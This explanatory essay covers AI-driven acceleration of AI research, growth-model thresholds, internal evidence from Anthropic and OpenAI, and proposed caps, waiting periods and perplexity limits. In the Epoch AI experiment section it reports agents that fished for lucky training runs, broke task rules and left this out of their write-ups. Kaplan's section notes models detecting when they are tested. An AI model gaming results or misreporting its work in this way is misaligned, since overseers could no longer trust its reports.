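A developer can catch up by copying its competitors, but to get ahead it has to make discoveries of its own. Even if it learned a competitor's methods on the day a new model came out, it would need perhaps three months to train its own model. That delay matters more when progress is faster. If AI improves 2.25-fold a year, a developer three months behind has a 1.2-fold disadvantage. If AI improves 130-fold a year, as in Ord's example where each trip around the loop takes one month, the disadvantage is 3.4-fold. The leader can also keep its best model private and use it to speed up its own research.

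The chance of an explosion, however, may not depend on whether a follower overtakes the leader. Copying could bring a follower to the point where its own AI systems can do AI research, and a strong enough feedback loop could then produce an explosion. Capping only the leader would slow the supply of new methods and answers to copy, but an uncapped follower with enough chips could become the new leader.

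### A cap on every developer

A cap on all developers would close several of these routes. Chips and money could not go to an uncapped competitor, companies could not escape the limit by training abroad, and nobody could distil a new model that someone else had trained without limits. Published methods and existing models would remain available, though, and developers would keep finding more efficient algorithms. Chip companies could also continue to use AI in their own research. If the cap limited the number of chips rather than operations, each faster chip they designed would let developers do more computation under it.

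Chip production is easier to limit than the spread of ideas, because it is slow and concentrated. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Forethought expects that an explosion driven by both software and chip design would involve the United States and some other countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Several governments would then have a chance to slow it. An explosion driven by software alone would probably begin in the United States, on chips that AI companies already had. Restricting new chips would not stop it, so a cap would have to limit how many existing chips developers could use for research.

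## How strong the feedback loop is inside AI companies

A cap on chips and staff is more likely to stop AI progress from accelerating if the feedback loop in AI research is weak. The loop's strength depends on how much a better model contributes to the research behind the next one. Economists have tried to calculate that contribution from public data, and in autumn 2026 new evidence came from inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

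### How much each gain in ability must add to research

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each extra point must raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers.

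Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so 1% more research effort has gone with about 1% more efficiency. In Epoch AI's data, 1% more training compute raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more efficiency does the same. On that assumption, 1% more research effort raises the score by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must raise research effort by at least another 1%, so each point must raise research effort by at least about 15% (1% / 0.065 ≈ 15%).

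The actual gain seems to be below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff thought Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09). To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

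The threshold itself depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, which is Gundlach's figure for small training runs, to Anson Ho's 10-fold, which also counts improvements made after pre-training. Repeating the calculation with each estimate gives very different thresholds:

| Efficiency growth per year | Basis | Research gain needed per point |
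|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach, small training runs | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach, largest training runs | 18% |
| 3-fold | Used by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill, all stages of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | Ho, all stages of training | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point would be enough only in the last row. If efficiency improves more slowly in small training runs, a cap on training run size would also make the loop harder to sustain.

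The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues based their threefold figure on staff and experiment compute, and left out the rapid growth of research inference because they assumed its share of spending was still small. If that share is already large, research effort has been growing faster than threefold. Each 1% increase in effort then raises efficiency by less than they assumed, and the threshold is above 15%.

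### Doubts about the fourfold gain

The fourfold figure comes from a survey of 130 Anthropic employees in March 2026, according to The Decoder. The employees were estimating the effect of Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points are for different models. Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat lower, and Cunningham and colleagues call a fourfold gain "very likely to be an overestimate".

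People find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. It objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

Experiments would be more reliable, but they have become difficult to run. In a METR trial in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the new trial probably underestimates the speed-up.

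Two other estimates fall below fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The best models gained about 14 points on Epoch AI's index over a year, so the estimated multiplier grew by about 3% per point. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, based an estimate on Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

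Even an accurate figure for the gain in staff productivity would overstate the gain in research, because research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold (4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6). That is a gain of about 3% per point, a fifth of what the feedback loop needs.

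In September 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The low end of that range agrees with the calculation above. The delay could still be short, because an average over past models hides any recent strengthening. If most of the gain came with the last few points, the loop is already much stronger than the average. The gap also depends on how fast efficiency grows, which is disputed. With Ho's 10-fold figure, a gain of 3% per point would fall short by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 5.

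Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-2 could do almost nothing useful in a laboratory. Anthropic has also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. The 2025 Claude models made better decisions about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

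Companies' spending on agents gives another estimate of the gain. Figures from 2023 imply that one extra point on the index is worth about 15% to 30% more AI workers. The effect on research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers. If the share is 10%, a point adds at most 3%. For a point to add 15%, the share would have to be at least half. The figures are old, but the calculation shows that the loop can strengthen even if each new model is no bigger an improvement than the last, because companies are giving AI a larger part of the work.

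### Taking over more tasks and doing them more cheaply

A calculation from October 2026 puts AI closer to the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI objects that the standard growth equation lets quantity make up for any lack of quality. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

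Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks. AI can do some of them, only people can do the rest, and no task can fully replace another. As AI improves, it takes over more tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and does more work per chip on the tasks it already performs, which he calls efficiency.

With chips and staff fixed, an explosion requires both. If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks that people still do hold everything else up. If AI only takes over more tasks, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour more thinly. The two conditions are

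efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Here λ and β mean the same as in Jones's equation. When AI technology improves by 1%, the work done per chip rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The elasticity σ, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61, describes how easily one research task can replace another. At that value, unlimited AI labour could raise research output at most about 6-fold if people still had to do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if they had to do only a tenth.

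The returns equal ratios of growth rates, which researchers can estimate even though nobody can measure η, μ or β directly. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. On METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Better software accounts for about 46% of the growth in horizons, and rising compute for the rest. Counting only the growth from software gives capability returns of 3.45.

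Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges:

| | Main estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions met | | | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

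In this model, compute only runs AI researchers, and experiments and training need none. The 49% therefore leaves out the two shortages through which a cap would be most likely to stop an explosion, and including them would presumably lower it. Tadepalli also measures past research effort by staff alone. Using the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues use for staff and compute together would reduce efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.84. On the other hand, AI never takes over all research tasks in the model, and superhuman judgement about what to study counts only as a gain in efficiency. Because of these two assumptions, the simulations could understate the chance of an explosion.

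Neither condition depends on the number of chips, so capping the chips that run AI researchers would again only delay an explosion. Tadepalli suggests slowing efficiency gains instead. Lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would bring them to 1 and rule out an explosion in the model. But the estimated range for these returns is 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator could not tell whether a 6% cut was far too small or unnecessary. Limiting experiment compute might slow efficiency gains, but the model can't show by how much.

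Tadepalli's result is consistent with the 9% figure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what better models have added to research so far, while Tadepalli's conditions concern long-run growth. The loop could be too weak to accelerate now and still meet both conditions eventually.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The closest outside look at the loop in operation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The data covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times, according to passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

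Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After considering the other evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

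Part of the increase is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. The company's earlier estimate, which did not include the newest of these models, was 1.7. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and has otherwise kept its old pace.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would now be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them and seldom by contributing on its own.

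Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the company's August risk report with private data and found that the public version understated the acceleration.

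The evidence that remains in the public report includes informal polls from October. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those estimates were right and the two models were no more than about five points apart, the productivity gain per point would pass the 15% threshold. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and a productivity gain for individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

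The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the pace since then look more impressive.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That comes closer than any other evidence from inside a company to separating the effect of AI labour from that of compute. But it rules out only faster growth as a cause. Training compute was still growing, and Anthropic's AI researchers may have depended on that growth, as well as on more chips for experiments.

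A rough calculation can estimate how fast Anthropic would progress under a cap on compute. Suppose that half of its progress before October 2025 came from better software and half from growing compute, as Davidson and Houlden assumed for the industry. If the total pace has since doubled and compute still contributes as much as before, software progress must have tripled. Freezing compute would remove its contribution and leave progress at 1.5 times the old overall pace. This is an upper limit because some of the software gains probably needed the growing compute, though METR's public evidence cannot show how many did.

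METR saw no shortage of algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in its conclusion. The forecast is for a company that keeps acquiring chips, not one whose chips are capped.

A single doubling of the pace doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself, because a company that gives every researcher a good assistant may speed up once and then stay at the new pace.

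### What agents do at OpenAI

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a second report on how AI is changing its research. The report estimates how often coding agents finish real research tasks without human help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

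The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them, and 25% of those to write the code that runs and serves models. Agents that can monitor a training run but usually can't launch one save researchers time, but researchers are still needed. As OpenAI acknowledges, researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. If they learned to give agents the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the models had not improved.

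Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, up 62% from September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Each day, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's report on OpenAI. This continues the shift of research compute towards coding agents that OpenAI announced in July.

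We cannot tell from list prices what the computing costs OpenAI or what share of its research budget goes to agents. Knowing that share would help us estimate how much another point of ability adds to research and how many chips a cap on research compute would have to cover.

What researchers would give up to keep coding agents is a better guide to what the agents are worth. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, each person is getting about 1.7 times as much done. That is well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, and close to the answers in METR's survey. The question was hypothetical, though, and a team might manage for three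 months with losses that would hurt it over a year.

People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

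So far, OpenAI's models have not improved much faster despite the surge in agent use. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index. That is only 17% more than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024, and the two figures cover different periods and sets of models. But most of the growth in agent use came after May 2026, so much of its effect may not yet show in finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions that more research activity does not by itself mean faster scientific progress.

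OpenAI's figures cannot separate the effect of AI labour from the effect of compute. Its first report, in September, showed that experiments per researcher reached a record in August. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex and a larger supply of chips (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). Agents may have prepared more experiments, or researchers may have run more because they had more chips. If compute were capped, the gains from agents might continue while the gains from extra chips stopped. OpenAI expects compute to become more of a constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

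### Whether AI can invent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each agent had to find an idea, program it, run experiments and analyse the results without human help. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was too new for either model to have seen it in training, and the agents had no internet access.

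Each agent could use 3,000 hours of GPU time, or about four chips running for a month. Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that improvement, but its method made training much slower. After the testers allowed for the extra time and excluded gains from breaking the task's rules, 15% remained, and that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

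Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. In its notes, Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all in its own. People at a company would have to check such work closely, which would take back part of the time the agents saved. The repeated runs also used chip time without producing any knowledge, and that waste would hurt a developer more under a cap.

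These models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as finding one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra partly rebuilt the method and got the best score of any model, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 could not match the published result either, although Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

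The test covers a single invention and only a few attempts, so it can't show how often AI would succeed across AI research. It also leaves out the way companies mostly use AI today, with people choosing the direction and correcting mistakes. But the failures suggest that the acceleration at Anthropic still depends on its human researchers, unless its unreleased models are much better at this work than Sol and Fable 5.

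Epoch AI fixed the amount of chip time, so growth in compute cannot explain what the agents achieved. But Epoch AI did not give human researchers the same budget or test the agents with larger and smaller budgets, so the result doesn't show whether the agents lacked good ideas or enough experiments to find them. Separating the effects of AI labour and compute would require an experiment that randomly varies the amount of each, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published one.

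## Limits proposed in law and by AI companies

Legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed several limits on AI development without waiting for better evidence about the feedback loop. Most would restrict the construction of data centres, the use of AI in research, or how capable a model may become, while few would cap research compute (C in the growth equation).

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What it would leave free |
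|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement (2025) | Training compute, chips, and research towards more capable general AI | Narrow AI |
| Data centre moratorium bill (March 2026) | New data centres | Existing data centres, research |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Capability reached, and advanced development until a regulator has rules | Development in other countries, unless they agree to stop |
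| Casar's ban on recursive self-improvement (November 2026) | Use of AI to build better AI | Research by people, growth in chips |
| Anthropic's waiting period (November 2026) | Use of each new model in capability research for 14 days | Compute, older models, safety research |
| OpenAI's perplexity limits (November 2026) | How well a model predicts text after the first stage of training | Later training, number of copies |

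### Training compute and research together

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early proposal to limit computing power, contains a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A cap on compute alone works only if more efficient algorithms cannot make up for the shortage, so it becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

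The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition of countries prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. That limit is far stricter now than it would have been a few years ago. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Even a limit of 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of them.

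The coalition would also restrict research that leads to more capable general AI, while still allowing narrow systems. This would slow the discovery of algorithms that would weaken the first restriction. It also covers outside improvement, at least within the coalition, because universities and rival companies could not legally do the research either. The main gap is that a small team could secretly look for a method that needs very little compute, of the kind Byrnes expects, even though the search would be illegal. The draft's methods for catching secret violations also would not stop a country from breaking the agreement openly.

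### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The bill would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Existing data centres would keep running, so the bill would come closer to freezing the number of chips in use than to cutting it. It would stop an intelligence explosion only if the feedback loop cannot speed up without more chips. Companies could also build data centres abroad or put faster chips into existing ones.

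In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would limit capability instead. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity and, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, adds that the United States would have to seek international agreements to the same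 end.

A ban on a level of ability doesn't depend on compute being scarce, since it applies whatever resources a developer uses to get there. But someone has to recognise the level before a model passes it, and developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. The definition is also very broad, and Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would make today's AI illegal. Yet the definition would not clearly cover a specialised system that did only AI research, although the temporary pause might. The bill has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found it unclear how much support it would get.

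Reason reported that Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would stop the feedback loop in which improved AI adds to the research workforce. AI would still improve, because companies could keep buying chips and human researchers could keep inventing algorithms.

It would be hard to decide how much use of AI in AI research to prohibit. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so a ban on any use would outlaw the way they work now. A ban on full automation would be easier to define, but a company could comply by keeping a few people in the process, and acceleration might become self-sustaining while people still do part of the research.

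### Anthropic's threshold and waiting period

In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to slow or pause AI development, which would restrict nothing until someone used it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic's own pledge at the time applied only if every rival did the same. That condition addresses the risk that an uncapped competitor takes over, but it also lets any one competitor cancel the slowdown.

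In September, the company's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei thought AI was by then beginning to help build its own successors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

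Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress, whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. After METR reported that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

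Meeting a threshold can slow the loop only through what the company does next, because it does not use up or withhold any resource. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and describes some first steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable, though research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, and has delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks.

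A waiting period lengthens the generation time, which is the time one trip around the loop takes, rather than limiting compute. If every trip had to include a wait, Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity, but growth could still be very fast. The table is based on the assumptions that each trip raises algorithmic efficiency by 50% and that the whole wait is added to the trip.

| Wait after each new model | Yearly growth if a trip otherwise takes 3 months | Yearly growth if a trip otherwise takes 1 month |
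|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1-fold | 130-fold |
| 14 days | 4.1-fold | 28-fold |
| 60 days | 2.7-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 90 days | 2.3-fold | 3.4-fold |

A fixed wait therefore matters more as the loop gets faster. The real slowdown would be smaller than in the table, because the company can keep using its previous model and its chips during the wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. If a runaway process took six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, he argues, the waits would add 12 weeks in total. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it keeps to the schedule, and that the company itself decides which research is about safety and which about capabilities.

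### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest using a measure from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an article by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

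Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. To measure perplexity, researchers take a text that the model did not see in training and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

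perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call the log-perplexity of a newly pretrained model its pretraining loss, and use it to track progress before later training begins.

OpenAI measures its models on its own code. Pachocki links several values to the abilities that appeared when models reached them:

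| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

Pachocki proposes limiting a model's perplexity score instead of waiting for a dangerous ability to show up in tests, because nobody knew in advance which abilities would come with which score. Developers would promise not to cross a first limit until they could monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

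A cap on compute loosens as pretraining becomes more efficient, but this limit on perplexity does not, because better algorithms lower perplexity just as bigger training runs do. A METR employee, speaking personally in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute for roughly this reason. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A limit on compute would not restrict the gains from those advances.

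More efficient algorithms would still let a developer run more copies of a model that stays within the limit. The efficiency explosion that Ord describes could therefore still happen, though in Tadepalli's model it would eventually stall on the research tasks that only people can do.

A limit may also start to apply soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. According to thezvi, Ord suspects that the shape of the log-perplexity curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it.

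#### Kaplan's reply

In response, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

Loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

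| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

The measure is also easy to game. Kaplan argues in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that a developer can adjust its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. For instance, it might leave some code out of pretraining and train the model on it later.

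Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that does not do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. By contrast, its models with more pretraining have scored lower on automated tests for misalignment, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that these scores are hard to interpret because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

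Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". A second limit, on capability after training, would address much of Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning. Gaming is a harder problem. Companies use different data and split text into tokens differently, so even honestly reported scores are hard to compare, as Microsoft's AI chief has also objected. A shared test text would make scores easier to compare but would not reveal whether a developer had made its model look worse on purpose.

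Kaplan would track loss, capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, all together. This would be harder to game than any single number. But Kaplan's list depends on tests of models' capabilities, and models keep outgrowing such tests, which is why Pachocki turned to perplexity.

### A jump when the cap ends

A temporary cap may lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends. Suppose a government limits the size of training runs for three years but doesn't limit research. On the figures used earlier, better algorithms could raise effective training compute up to 27-fold in that time, compared with about 2,500-fold if training runs had also kept growing. If companies kept buying chips, they could make up the missing 90-fold or so in a single training run once the cap ended. Three years of change would then arrive in a few months, with no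 intermediate models to learn from. Kaplan has the same worry about a limit on loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

The size of the jump when a cap ends depends on what the cap leaves unrestricted. Limits on perplexity carry an especially high risk of a large jump, because Pachocki's avalanche of new methods could happen in small experiments while every large model stayed at the permitted level. If the cap also covers research compute, companies can accumulate fewer new methods while it lasts. Some of those methods would also fail in large models, and companies would need time after the cap ended to find out which. A limit on chip purchases would keep them from having spare hardware ready.

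Governments could also lift the cap in stages, which is how OpenAI's series of limits would work. If they let training runs grow threefold every six months, making up a 90-fold gap would take about two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's suggested conditions for lifting its restrictions include a years-long record of success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring.

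These are good answers if the cap ends as planned, but not if it collapses because a government withdraws or an election changes the law. Companies and governments have a strong motive to abandon a cap that has held back a lot of progress. But the jump would probably not take AI beyond the level it would have reached by the same date without a cap. Safety researchers will be better prepared for that level if they have used the time well, although they will have less time to react once the jump starts.

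### Checking research compute

A large training run uses thousands of chips in one network for weeks or months, so it is fairly easy to find. Research consists of many smaller jobs, and an inspector who sees a chip at work can't readily tell an experiment from a customer's request.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how well inspectors could enforce the research limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. This depends partly on how many chips it takes to test an idea. If it takes thousands, monitoring the chips is enough. But a cluster of 16 H100s, just small enough to escape monitoring under the draft, could do about 2×10^23 operations a year at 40% of its top speed. That is 100 times the compute used to train GPT-2, which was enough for about half of the innovations Barnett counted. Even the experiments behind DeepSeekMoE, one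 of the more demanding innovations, would take the cluster only about seven months.

The draft agreement estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, so governments could track where they work and encourage them to report violations. This advantage disappears once AI can do the research, because a secret project would no longer need to recruit anyone well known. It would still need chips to run its AI researchers, though, and a large AI workforce would be harder to hide than a small one. Research limits would therefore be easiest to enforce if governments introduced them before companies automated the work.

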